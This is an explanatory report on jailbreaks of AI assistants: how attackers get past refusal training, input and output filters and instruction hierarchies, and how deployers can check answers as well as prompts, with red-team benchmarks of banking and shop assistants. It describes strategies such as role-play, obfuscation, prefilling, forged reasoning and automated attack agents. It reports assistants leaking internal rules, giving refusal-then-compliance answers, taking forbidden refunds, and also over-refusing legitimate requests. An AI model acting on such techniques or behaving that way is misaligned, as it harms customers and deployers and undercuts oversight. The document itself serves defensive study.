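# Jailbreaks of deployed AI assistants and the case for checking answers as well as prompts

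## What is an LLM jailbreak, and where can it be stopped?

A jailbreak is a way of getting a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, to give an answer that its makers or operators meant it to withhold. That answer may be instructions for a crime, another customer's private data, or just something a shop does not want its assistant to say. People jailbreak both public chatbots and the assistants that banks and retailers build on the same models. A company can stop the attempt at several points between the user's message and the reply on the screen.

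### How a chat model answers, and why it refuses

An LLM writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model processes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Because the text so far includes the answer's earlier tokens, each token affects the ones after it.

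After its initial training on very large amounts of text, a model will continue almost anything, including a harmful request. In refusal training, the company trains the model further on selected examples until declining becomes the likely continuation of a prohibited request. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts this among the "model-level" defences, because it alters the model itself, and judges it effective in many cases but not foolproof. A likely reason is that training shifts the model's probabilities rather than giving it a list of forbidden topics to check, so an unusual wording of the same request can fall where the shift is weak. *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, traces misuse to the same difficulty, that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious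 ones. It adds that the US standards agency NIST and others have found that nobody can fully secure an AI system.

Two companies are often responsible for an AI assistant. The provider trains the model, and the deployer, such as a bank or a shop, builds an assistant with it. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both. The deployer steers the model with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. A bank might use it to limit the assistant to the bank's own products and forbid it from discussing other people's accounts.

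The model receives the system prompt and the user's words as text in a single sequence of tokens. Markers separate the two, and providers train their models to give the system prompt more weight. But this priority, like a trained refusal, is a learned tendency, and a user can try to overcome it in much the same way.

### The definition in MITRE ATLAS

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. MITRE created it because traditional cybersecurity models, though still essential, do not fully capture the attack paths that AI opens, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). ATLAS lists jailbreaking as technique AML.T0054. The current data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), defines it as an adversary inducing an LLM "to ignore, circumvent, or override its safety/alignment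 behaviors and/or guardrails" in order to draw out what the model should withhold. This definition covers attacks on both the provider's refusal training and any safeguards the deployer has added around the model.

MITRE ATLAS lists jailbreaking under two "tactics", its word for an attacker's goals. Under defence evasion, the attacker gets past the safeguards to obtain information, such as private data or the system prompt, or harmful content, such as malicious commands or messages for a targeted scam. Under privilege escalation, the attacker wants to use the assistant's tools. Many assistants can look up records or call other software, and a jailbroken one may do so for the attacker, or serve as a hidden channel for controlling other compromised systems. The second goal can matter more to a deployer, because the user could probably find an offensive paragraph elsewhere but has no other way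 into the company's order system.

The entry's maturity rating is "Realized". MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains maturity as the level of evidence behind a technique's use. A "Feasible" technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and a "Realized" technique has been used by attackers in real incidents.

ATLAS also separates two routes to a jailbreak. One is prompting, for which the entry lists nine common strategies, from role-play to encoding, along with programs that search for effective prompts automatically. The other is changing the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or the safety mechanisms attached to it. Someone who has a copy of the weights can retrain the model to refuse less, or edit out the parts responsible for refusing, and people share such "uncensored" versions in public model registries. This second route requires an openly published model or full access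 to a private one, and a provider's filters have no effect on a modified copy running on someone else's machine. An ordinary user of a hosted assistant can only send messages and read replies, so every attempt passes through the company's servers, where the company can inspect it.

### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Writers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, which ATLAS lists separately as AML.T0051. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those it was given. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote a post complaining about the confusion. In a passage reproduced in maxime.sh's blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, Willison describes jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model. Prompt injection is an attack on an application, and it works because the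 application joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt. If the application doesn't do this, Willison doesn't count the attack as prompt injection. The name comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a visitor's input as part of its own commands.

A jailbreak can happen without prompt injection. For example, someone might send a request directly to a model, with no developer's prompt, and get it to answer a prohibited question by wrapping the question in a short story.

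ATLAS case study AML.CS0067 gives an example of injection. Researchers planted instructions in content on GitHub, the code-hosting site. In their test set-up, Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent on GitHub projects, processed that content. The agent's file-reading tool then returned the settings of the process it ran in, including the secret key to the Anthropic service. In this scenario, the attacker never converses with the assistant, and the victim is whoever runs it.

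An attack can also be both an injection and a jailbreak. For example, a customer using a bank's assistant might pose as the bank and issue "new" standing instructions that get the assistant to write a scam message the model's training should have made it refuse. This is an injection because the customer's text displaces the bank's instructions, and a jailbreak because the assistant gives a prohibited answer. The text can also come from outside the conversation. Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, points out that content an attacker has planted can carry jailbreak framing.

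The catalogues separate jailbreaking from prompt injection less sharply than Willison does. MITRE divides prompt injection into direct (the user types it), indirect (it arrives in a web page, database or other source that the model reads) and triggered (a user's action or a system event sets it off). Its description of the direct form includes misusing the model to generate harmful content, which Willison would call jailbreaking. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, went further in 2025 by including jailbreaking in its entry on prompt injection, according to Real Python. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's August 2026 list ranked prompt injection first among LLM risks for the third year running, despite relatively few recorded incidents. A reader cannot tell from such a ranking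 how much of the concern is about jailbreaks.

### The pipeline in symbols

Much of the research on jailbreaks has tested models alone. A deployed assistant usually has filters around the model as well, and Xin and colleagues give a compact notation for the whole. Let P be the user's prompt and LLM(P) the model's answer to it. A filter is a function that returns a text unchanged if it judges the text safe, and otherwise returns nothing (written ⊥) or a stock reply. The system is then

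Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

which reads from the inside out. The inner filter checks the prompt, the model answers whatever gets through, and the outer filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The formula uses one name for both filters, but in practice they may be different programs with different rules. The outer one may also judge the answer together with the conversation that led to it, in which case it is an exchange classifier.

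Older tests counted an attack as successful if a judge, usually another model, found that LLM(P) met the attacker's harmful goal G. Xin and colleagues require three things at once, where Filter_bin is the filter's bare verdict, 1 for harmful and 0 for safe:

- Filter_bin(P) = 0, so the prompt passes the input filter.
- Filter_bin(LLM(P)) = 0, so the answer passes the output filter.
- Judge(G, Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))) = 1, so what finally reaches the user is harmful in the way the attacker wanted.

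The third condition is easy to overlook, because a refusal also passes an output filter. One attack in their experiments, AutoDAN, generates prompts by automated search. Against Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, it produced a harmful answer for 17% of the test requests without a filter. With OpenAI's moderation filter on both prompts and answers, 57% of the attempts went undetected. The success rate against the whole system still cannot exceed 17%, so most of the undetected attempts must have led to no harmful answer. Mistral-7B, another small open model, gave a harmful answer 98% of the time, and 37% of the attempts passed both checks. Since only 2% of attempts failed to produce a harmful answer, the success rate against the whole system must be between 35% and 37%. Both models are old and weak by the standards of 2026, but the same reasoning applies to any system. Neither a model's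 refusal rate nor a filter's detection rate is enough to work out how often an attack succeeds.

### Where an attempt can fail

The pipeline has three checks that act before delivery, and a fourth response comes later. The table sets them beside the mitigations in ATLAS.

| Where | What it examines | Who controls it | Mitigation in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The user's message, before the model answers | Provider, deployer or both | Guardrails (AML.M0020) |
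| The model's refusal | Everything the model reads, system prompt included | Provider through training, deployer through the system prompt | Alignment (AML.M0022) and guidelines (AML.M0021) |
| Output filter | The answer, during or after writing | Provider, deployer or both | Guardrails, in the general description only |
| Action on the account | The record of past conversations | Whoever runs the user's account | None with a link to AML.T0054 |

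ATLAS links one more mitigation to jailbreaking, the AI red team (AML.M0035), which MITRE added in July 2026. A red team attacks its own organisation's system with permission, and MITRE wants the organisation to use the jailbreaks that succeed to improve its guardrails, guidelines and training. Red teaming improves the checks in the table but does not itself block jailbreaks.

The table's entry for output filters reflects an oddity in MITRE's catalogue. The general description of guardrails covers prompts, retrieved documents, answers and the actions of AI agents, but the note on using guardrails against jailbreaking (AML.T0054) mentions only preventing harmful inputs. The corresponding note for data leakage is about detecting sensitive data in outputs. Like the jailbreaking note, GAO's summary of the mitigations NIST has identified mentions filtering user instructions but does not separately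 mention filtering answers. A deployer who worked only from the jailbreaking note could conclude that checking incoming messages is enough.

MITRE advises combining defences. It says guidelines are most effective when paired with guardrails, and in its text on alignment it warns that fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) can remove what a model learned earlier. A deployer that fine-tunes a provider's model on its own data may therefore lose the refusals that the provider tested.

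An attack on the whole system succeeds only if it passes every check before the answer is delivered. Its chance of success is the chance of passing the input filter, times the chance that the model then complies, times the chance that the resulting answer passes the output filter. If each check let one attempt in ten through, independently of the others, one attempt in a thousand would succeed. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a disguise that gets past the input filter may also get past the output filter, which would make the true figure higher. The dependence can also favour the defender. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced attacks did not escape detection without also working less well on the model.

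If an assistant can use tools, checks have to happen before it acts as well as before it delivers an answer. Blocking the message that announces a refund is too late if the model has already issued the refund. MITRE's description of guardrails includes checks on tool requests before the system executes them, with human approval for actions that are irreversible or have a high impact.

Acting on an account cannot undo an answer the user has already read, but it can limit further attempts. MITRE notes that attackers revise their prompts until one works. If each independent try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of getting at least one prohibited answer is about 5% after 50 tries and about 63% after a thousand. Suspending the account after the first few dozen suspicious messages keeps the attacker's chance near 5%, at least until they open another account. ATLAS describes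 the necessary tools, which are identity checks with query monitoring (AML.M0019) and logging of inputs and outputs (AML.M0024), but it links them to prompt injection, not jailbreaking.

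## How do users get an assistant to give a prohibited answer?

Refusal training makes a model likely to decline a prohibited request, so a jailbreak prompt has to change the text until an answer becomes more likely. MITRE's ATLAS entry *LLM Jailbreak* lists nine common strategies for doing this, and attackers often combine several in one prompt.

### The nine strategies in ATLAS

In instruction override, the user claims to cancel or replace the rules the assistant started with. Although the model is trained to favor the deployer's instructions, it can still follow a user's message that is forceful or sounds official.

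Users can ask the model to role-play a character who would answer freely. Models learn to write in many voices during their initial training, and refusal training mostly teaches them to decline in the assistant's voice. When a model writes as another character, it is likely to say what that character would say.

Users can give the assistant a competing high-priority goal that makes the prohibited answer look like a necessary step in a legitimate task, such as finishing an evaluation or meeting a specification. Companies train models to complete tasks, and a refusal would leave this one unfinished. One of MITRE's examples presents compliance as a way of following safety guidelines.

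Users can ask for the prohibited content as part of a fictional or hypothetical scenario, such as a story, a screenplay or a lesson. The request then resembles the many harmless creative writing requests that the model has learned to fulfil, but any working instructions in the response are just as usable as they would be in a direct answer.

A user can also leave the harmful purpose out of a request by asking for an analysis, a template or an edge case that includes the withheld material. This removes one of the clues that would otherwise trigger a refusal. Teachers and content moderators send similar requests for good reasons, so a company cannot simply train the model to refuse them all.

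Obfuscation disguises a request by encoding it, translating it or using euphemisms. A capable model can still work out the meaning, but the text doesn't look much like the examples in its refusal training.

A user can constrain the output format by demanding code, a table or a strict data structure. The model usually refuses in a sentence or two of polite prose, which would break the format, so its training to follow formatting instructions works against refusing.

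In gradual escalation, also called Crescendo, the user spreads the attempt over several messages. The first is harmless and each later one goes slightly further, so no single message goes far beyond what the conversation already contains. The security firm SpecterOps points out in *This One Weird Trick* (2025) that such prompts build on the model's own earlier output, which is part of the text the model is continuing.

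In affirmation, the user adds words of agreement so that the model begins its answer as if it had already accepted the request. Complying is then the natural way to continue.

Some of these strategies stay effective longer than others. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested commercial AI products and found that storytelling was particularly effective, while DAN, a once-popular persona prompt, worked less often than it used to. People publish prompts that work, and providers then train against them.

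### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two hypotheses in *Jailbroken* for why refusal training fails, and later work still starts from them. The first is competing objectives. Companies train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can ask the model to begin its answer with an innocent-looking sentence. Training discourages the model from refusing such a harmless instruction. Once the sentence is there, a refusal would be unlikely to follow it in the kind of text the model originally learned from.

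The second hypothesis is mismatched generalisation. Initial training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can be competent in areas where it never learned to refuse. Obfuscated requests are the clearest example. A request for an unusual output format can exploit both weaknesses, because it rules out the standard refusal and differs from the examples in the model's safety training.

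Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control with no attack, on 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. Asking GPT-4 to open its answer with a compliant phrase worked on 22% of the requests, but asking it to open with a plain greeting worked on only 6%. Telling it to avoid the typical wording of a refusal worked on 25%, and reversing those rules worked on none. These comparisons suggest that the content of the instructions mattered, not just the presence of extra text. GPT-4's greater ability also made it more vulnerable to one form of encoded request, which succeeded 34% of the time against it but only 3% of the time against GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model that mostly failed to understand the request.

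Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack against it failed. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other method succeeded. Wei and colleagues concluded that neither training against known attacks nor building larger models would be enough to prevent jailbreaks.

All these models are long out of date, and the researchers had no access to their internals. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two ideas as a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were not well enough understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds behavioural evidence for mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that the model resists when each is used alone.

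Research on open models has since supplied more direct evidence. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, examined activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the activations for 300 harmful prompts, subtracted the average for 300 harmless ones, and scaled the result to length one:

v = normalise(mean activation, harmful − mean activation, harmless)

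The result is a direction in activation space. The further a new prompt's activations point along it, the stronger the corresponding signal. A direction taken at the last token of the user's request tracks whether the content is harmful, while one taken at the markers just after the request tracks whether the model is about to refuse. The two signals don't always occur together, so a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

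Three kinds of attack affected the model's harm and refusal signals differently. Persona prompts suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, as expected under the competing objectives hypothesis. Requests disguised as code suppressed both, which fits mismatched generalisation. Prompts that another model had reworded to sound acceptable suppressed only the harm signal, and the target model complied even though its refusal signal stayed active. Neither 2023 hypothesis neatly explains this last result.

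*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined role-play more closely by recording the activations of three open models as they played 275 characters. The characters differed mainly in how far they lay from the models' default assistant, with consultants and reviewers near it and ghosts and bards far away. Persona jailbreaks drew harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Keeping the activations within the assistant's normal range cut harmful answers by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. The paper concludes that training ties a model only loosely to its assistant character.

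### Whose instructions count

Instruction override succeeds when a model gives a user's text the weight that belongs to the deployer's. OpenAI's researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, set out the intended ranking. The provider's system message comes first, then the deployer's message, the user's, and finally the results of tools. Let B₀ be the set of all possible answers, and let Cᵢ be the answers that the i-th source in this order would accept. Then

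Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that leaves at least one answer, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranked one. If a bank's customer asks for a reply in French, the model can comply. But it should ignore a request for a neighbour's balance, because no answer would satisfy both the customer and the bank.

Models do not apply the rule reliably. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) traces some failures to the model internally giving too much weight to the user's request. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a likely cause. They placed identical passages of neutral text between the markers for each role and trained a simple classifier to identify the markers from the model's activations. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the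 effect of the markers. The researchers then applied it to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With correct markers, the classifier assigned the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was still 85% when the researchers marked the entire conversation as the user's words.

The way a passage was written had outweighed its label. This helps explain why official-sounding text in a customer's message can carry some of the authority of the deployer's rules, a weakness that the 2023 account did not include. More training can reduce the problem. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between higher- and lower-ranked instructions. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, the share of answers that kept to the higher-ranked instructions rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, though about one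 attempt in eight still succeeded. The model also did slightly worse in ordinary chat, where its answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Affirmation exploits a weakness that Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) described in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Let x be a request, h a harmful answer to it and h₁ the first token of that answer. The probability of the whole answer is

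P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can bring this product close to zero by reducing only the first factor, the probability that the model starts a harmful answer. If something then makes the model start one, little stops it from continuing.

Qi and colleagues found that the refusal-trained models they studied differed most from the same models without refusal training in the first few tokens of an answer. When Llama-2-7B without refusal training was given the opening of a refusal, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to as little as 2%. When the researchers instead gave the refusal-trained version the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time, and 57% of the time with forty tokens.

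The training process makes such a shortcut likely. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, so their examples don't show a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. When a company trains a model on the model's own answers, one that reliably refuses at the start rarely produces harmful text later in the answer for the training to penalise. Qi and colleagues therefore wrote 256 artificial examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal. After further training that included them, the 42% fell to 3% and the 57% to under 5%. The training was less effective against an attack that searches automatically for a disruptive string of characters, whose success rate on a similar set of requests fell from 37% to 18%.

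Some developer interfaces let the caller write the start of the model's answer. Kien Do of TrendAI Research tried this on 11 models. Three blocked it, and the other eight were at least partly vulnerable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a repair, training in stages, against a standard method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Staged training suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

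Signs of harm also become easier to detect once the model starts answering, even if the prompt hid them. In experiments by Chua and colleagues, persona prompts and rewordings suppressed one of the two signals in the request, but both were strong within the first 32 tokens of the answer, by which point the model had already started to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the harm signal grows clearer as an answer gets longer, provided it is measured at the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The researchers inserted these markers partway through the answer.

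Chua and colleagues used this finding to train models so that a harm signal in either the request or the answer also activates refusal. The average success rate of four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, fell from 43% to 9%. In one test of harmless requests that sound alarming, the model refused 3.5%, down from 10.9%. The success rate of attacks disguised as code fell only from 35% to 29%, because they produced almost no harm signal for the training to strengthen. A rival method cut average attack success on another small model to 2%, but that model then refused every harmless request in the same test. The researchers have not yet tested their method against attackers who know how it works.

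### The effect of reasoning before answering

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which gives them room to decode a disguised request and notice that it conflicts with their rules. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes training for this purpose. The researchers used another model to rewrite half of the user prompts to conflict with the system prompt, and rewarded the model in training for resolving the conflict correctly. Reasoning models can be very resistant to familiar attacks. Ye and colleagues report success rates of 0% to 4% for standard jailbreaks against six OpenAI reasoning models, including three from the GPT-5 family.

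The same researchers then added fabricated reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to the user's message. Average success rose to about 60%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones, but the same arguments in a different style succeeded only 10% of the time. This suggests the attack worked mainly because the model treated the forged text as conclusions it had already reached, as the classifier's results would suggest, rather than because the arguments were persuasive.

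Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals even without an attack. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) studied open models trained to reason using harmless material such as mathematics and code. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, and the reasoning versions with 60% to 95%. In more than 85% of cases where a model reasoned its way to compliance, it had correctly identified the request as harmful in its written reasoning.

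Attackers can also break a harmful aim into steps that each look like a legitimate part of solving a problem. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) found that these attacks nearly always succeeded against unprotected reasoning models. Its defence separates the authorised task from untrusted text and checks the written reasoning for consistency. With this defence, the attacks succeeded 15% of the time or less on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, two models from 2025. An older defence stopped one of these attacks almost completely but let another through 85% of the time. This evidence suggests that reasoning helps most when the developer has trained it for safety and something checks it.

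### Automated search

A person looking for a jailbreak by hand tries a wording, reads the reply, guesses why it failed and tries another. The results depend on that person's patience and knowledge of the model. In an automated search, a program proposes a prompt and sends it to the assistant, a judge scores the answer, and the program uses the score to choose its next prompt.

Guo and colleagues use this kind of loop for defence. During training, an attacking model without safeguards receives the rules it must get the target to break and a limited number of tries. After each try, it receives the result and some diagnostic information. The target then trains on the final prompt. As the target improves, the attacker has to find harder prompts. The judge is a short program, because the researchers chose rules that software can check, such as not revealing a PIN. Judging whether free text is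 harmful usually takes another language model.

MITRE distinguishes programs that automate the strategies people use from programs that optimise a string of tokens directly. The first kind writes readable prompts, while the second tends to produce nonsense, which filters can spot more easily. An optimiser is often set only to make the answer likely to begin by agreeing to the request, since that is much easier to measure than how harmful a whole answer is. It can calculate which changes to the string should help if it has a copy of the model's weights, but otherwise it has to rely on the model's replies, as an ordinary user would.

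A general-purpose reasoning model can now carry out a whole jailbreak conversation. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four such models written instructions and let them talk to nine target models for ten turns, with no further human help. The attacking models planned their approach without showing it to the target, opened with harmless messages and then escalated. They used flattery or rapport-building in 85% of cases, an educational or research framing in 69% and a hypothetical in 66%. Most of these tactics were in their instructions, and the models added few of their own.

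For 68 of the 70 harmful requests in the test, at least one conversation produced an answer with the highest harm score. Each request had 36 pairings of attacker and target, so this figure overstates the success of a single attempt. Still, when the researchers put the requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant target gave such an answer only about 4% of the time. The attacking models also differed widely in skill. Qwen3 235B often revealed its plan to the target and mostly failed.

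Someone using such a system only needs to know what they want and how to start the program. The program handles the wording and the judge supplies the feedback, so the user doesn't have to understand refusal training, invent a disguise or work out why an attempt failed. The program can also repeat the process for many requests. But a search against a hosted model leaves a long run of failed attempts in the company's logs, which is much easier to notice than one prompt that works the first time.

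## What can go wrong when a company's customer assistant is jailbroken?

Someone who jailbreaks a public chatbot gets text that its provider wanted to withhold. A jailbroken customer assistant can give away more, because the company has connected the model to its own business. How much more depends on what the company lets the model access.

### What a deployment adds to the model

A bank's system prompt can contain internal rules, such as when to check identity or hand the customer to a member of staff. Larger deployments also give the model internal documents to search, access to customer records, and tools that change those records. In *FraudBench*, Pai and Xian (2026) built a simulated bank of this kind, with 698 internal documents, 125 fictional customers and 17 tools for jobs such as resetting a PIN, filing a dispute or moving money. They argue that an assistant needs such access to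 complete any non-trivial task, but that this access also lets a caller reach internal data through conversation alone.

The assistant also answers in the company's name, so customers have reason to believe it. A customer who would double-check a general chatbot may act at once on the same statement from their bank's assistant. This trust matters a little less in a jailbreak, because the person reading the answer is usually the person who asked for it. Other customers are at risk if the attacker passes the answer on to them or plants text that changes what the assistant tells them.

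### Three kinds of harm

The harm most specific to a deployment is fraud against the company or its customers. A jailbroken assistant might issue a refund that the policy forbids, change the contact details on another person's account, or explain how to word a false claim. An assistant with tools can complete the fraud in one conversation, while a fraudster who gets only advice still has to get past the company's other controls. Leaks of customers' personal data mostly belong here, because fraudsters use such data to take over accounts. TELUS Digital's *How well have you tested your CX AI models, chatbots and agents?*, a podcast on customer service AI, treats leaks as a separate harm, since a leak can by itself get the company into legal trouble.

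An assistant can also produce harmful instructions unrelated to the business. For example, a shop's help desk might explain how to make a weapon. The main harm to the company is embarrassment. The danger to the public is roughly the same as if the user had jailbroken the same model elsewhere, and some people argue that the information is available anyway.

A jailbroken assistant can also disclose internal criteria, a harm that is harder to notice. A bank, for example, has rules about how it scores applicants, which claims it pays without investigating and when it calls in a fraud specialist. Nobody loses anything immediately when the assistant reveals such a rule, and the answer may look dull, but a fraudster can then shape an application or claim to fit the rule. The deployer has more direct control over this harm than over the others, because a rule that is kept out of the prompt and the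 searchable documents cannot leak from them. However, an assistant usually needs to see a rule to apply it.

### From an honest question to a fraudulent one

Suppose that a bank customer asks the assistant about six things in a single conversation.

| Step | What the customer wants to know | Who asks this | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to dispute a card payment | Anyone who sees a payment they don't recognise | Answer |
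| 2 | How long the bank takes to decide | Anyone waiting for their money | Answer |
| 3 | What evidence to send if a parcel never arrived | Honest buyers, mostly | Answer |
| 4 | Why the bank turns disputes down | Customers whose claim failed, and people planning a false one | Answer in general terms |
| 5 | Which disputes the bank accepts without investigating | Few honest customers need this | Decline, because it is an internal criterion |
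| 6 | How people get false disputes accepted | Fraudsters, and a few researchers and journalists | Decline, because it helps with fraud |

The first four questions are legitimate. The answer to the fourth would also help a fraudster, but refusing to give it would be unfair to customers who want to know why they lost. The conversation becomes a jailbreak only if the assistant gives a substantive answer to the fifth or sixth question. The earlier questions make such an answer easier to get, as in the gradual escalation described above.

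The bank can't avoid the problem by keeping its assistant off the subject of disputes. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, notes that companies must recognise when a customer is raising a dispute, and that chatbots tend to be bad at this. One customer complained that a bank's chat service had twice promised to open a dispute that never appeared in the online account. An assistant that treats every question about disputes as suspicious would lead to more complaints like this.

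Whether a request is acceptable can also depend on something the customer said earlier. If a customer mentions that a parcel arrived and later asks the assistant to file a claim for non-delivery, the claim is false, even though the request looks the same as an honest one. Pai and Xian built their tests around requests that can be correct or prohibited depending on what came before them. Nine of the tests involved disputes or refund claims that the customer's own statements contradicted. Of the four assistants they tried, the best handled seven of the nine safely and the worst handled two.

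### Leal's 24 banking assistants

The most widely quoted figures on jailbroken bank assistants come from *I Tested 24 AI Banking Chatbots; They Were All Exploitable* by Leal (2026), the lead applied AI researcher at TELUS Digital, which provides customer service technology and outsourcing. Leal set up 24 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers as customer service assistants for a bank and attacked them with automated prompts. The attacks worked at least occasionally on every model. Success rates ranged from 1% to over 64%, and the most effective categories of attack averaged above 30%.

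Leal describes several of the attacks but does not list the categories. A request that claimed to come from a researcher produced a creditworthiness formula, with the weights for payment history, credit use and mix of accounts. A request about formatting produced detailed eligibility rules meant for staff. Another prompt presented refusal as a sign of malfunction, and the assistant wrote several paragraphs of invented customer testimonials for the bank's products.

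Despite the title, these were models that Leal had configured, not the live assistants of 24 banks. Leal also calls the leaked scoring logic proprietary but does not say whether the test's system prompt contained it. If it did not, the model may have made up a plausible formula. That would still be a problem for a bank, because customers might believe the formula, but it would be of little use to a fraudster.

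Leal was most concerned about the "refusal but engagement" pattern, in which the assistant says it cannot help and then supplies the substance anyway. An opening refusal usually kept the rest of the answer harmless in the experiments by Qi and colleagues, but it did not do so here. The pattern can also mislead anyone who reviews conversations quickly, because the first sentence makes it look as if the safeguards worked.

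### The larger TELUS Digital benchmark

TELUS Digital (2026) published a second edition in May, with 34 models from ten providers. Each model played a bank's assistant, with instructions on which topics it could and could not help with. To generate realistic attacks, the company took open models, removed the effects of their safety training and retrained them to behave like an attacker. *620,000 AI attacks*, its summary of the results, reports a set of 750 attacks in 15 categories. There were more than 620,000 attempts in total, so each model must have faced each attack about 24 times on average.

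The attacks' success rates ranged from 1.3% to 93%, depending on the model. Ten models stayed below 5%, and five of those were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Most models popular with businesses were above 40%. Attacks succeeded 19.9% of the time against models that reason before answering and 55.1% of the time against the rest. They succeeded 86% of the time against small models, with at most 10 billion parameters, which matters for a company tempted to use one to save money on a simple help desk. Attacks involving privacy, fraud or cybersecurity worked on every model at least some of the time.

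The attacks were repeated because a model may block an attack nine times and fail on the tenth. Bret Kinsella, who runs the company's AI software business, recommends between 20 and 72 repetitions. An attack that works 4% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 72 times in a row (0.96⁷² ≈ 0.05). A company that tries it only once or twice will probably see it fail and conclude that its assistant is safe.

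TELUS Digital sells Fuel iX Fortify, the testing software behind the benchmark, so it gains when companies worry about their assistants. The benchmark's figures do not measure the chance of defrauding a bank, because several of the categories, such as terrorism and self-harm, have little to do with banking, and because the company presents the results as a measure of the safety trained into each model. It says that guardrails could greatly reduce the risk for any of the models.

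Test results also depend on how failure is defined. TELUS Digital counts an answer as a failure if the model declines and then adds related information that could be misused or damage the company's reputation. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) gives a refusal followed by general educational guidance its own label and counts it in the model's favour. The same answer could therefore lower a model's score in one test and raise it in the other. In the dispute example, the sensible approach is to judge the content of what the assistant adds after declining the sixth question. It can still explain that false claims are fraud and how the honest process works, but not how false claims succeed.

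### Tests by other researchers

In the closest academic counterpart to Leal's test, attacks on a bank assistant succeeded between 13% and 17% of the time. For *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) wrote 100 messages seeking benefits that the company had not authorised, covering ten kinds of customer service, and sent them to five models. Two of those models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, also judged the replies, scoring each from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack. Attacks succeeded more often against the airline assistant (about 56%) and the hotel front desk (about 28%). The most effective technique was to split a request into parts that looked harmless separately.

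Zhang used an average of ten messages per setting, so the gap between airlines and banks may partly reflect the choice of messages. The assistants had no tools, so a "success" meant getting a promise or information, not a payment. Zhang also scored only the first reply, whereas a real customer can keep arguing.

Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACT-Bench*, tested what happens when the customer does keep arguing and the assistant can act. They built a simulated shop with 33 tools and gave the assistant a written policy that the customer could not see. Another model, playing the customer, then tried to talk the assistant into something that the policy expressly prohibited, such as sending a refund to an outside email address as a new gift card without approval. Let e be the state of the shop's database at the end and e* the state it should be in if the assistant handles everything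 properly. Then

failure = 1 if the assistant used a forbidden tool or e ≠ e*, and 0 otherwise,

with some tolerance for differences in wording. Assistants based on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, failed between 28% and 48% of the time. These rates overstate the number of forbidden actions. After giving up on the attack, the simulated customer often asked for something legitimate, and an assistant that refused this too had also failed.

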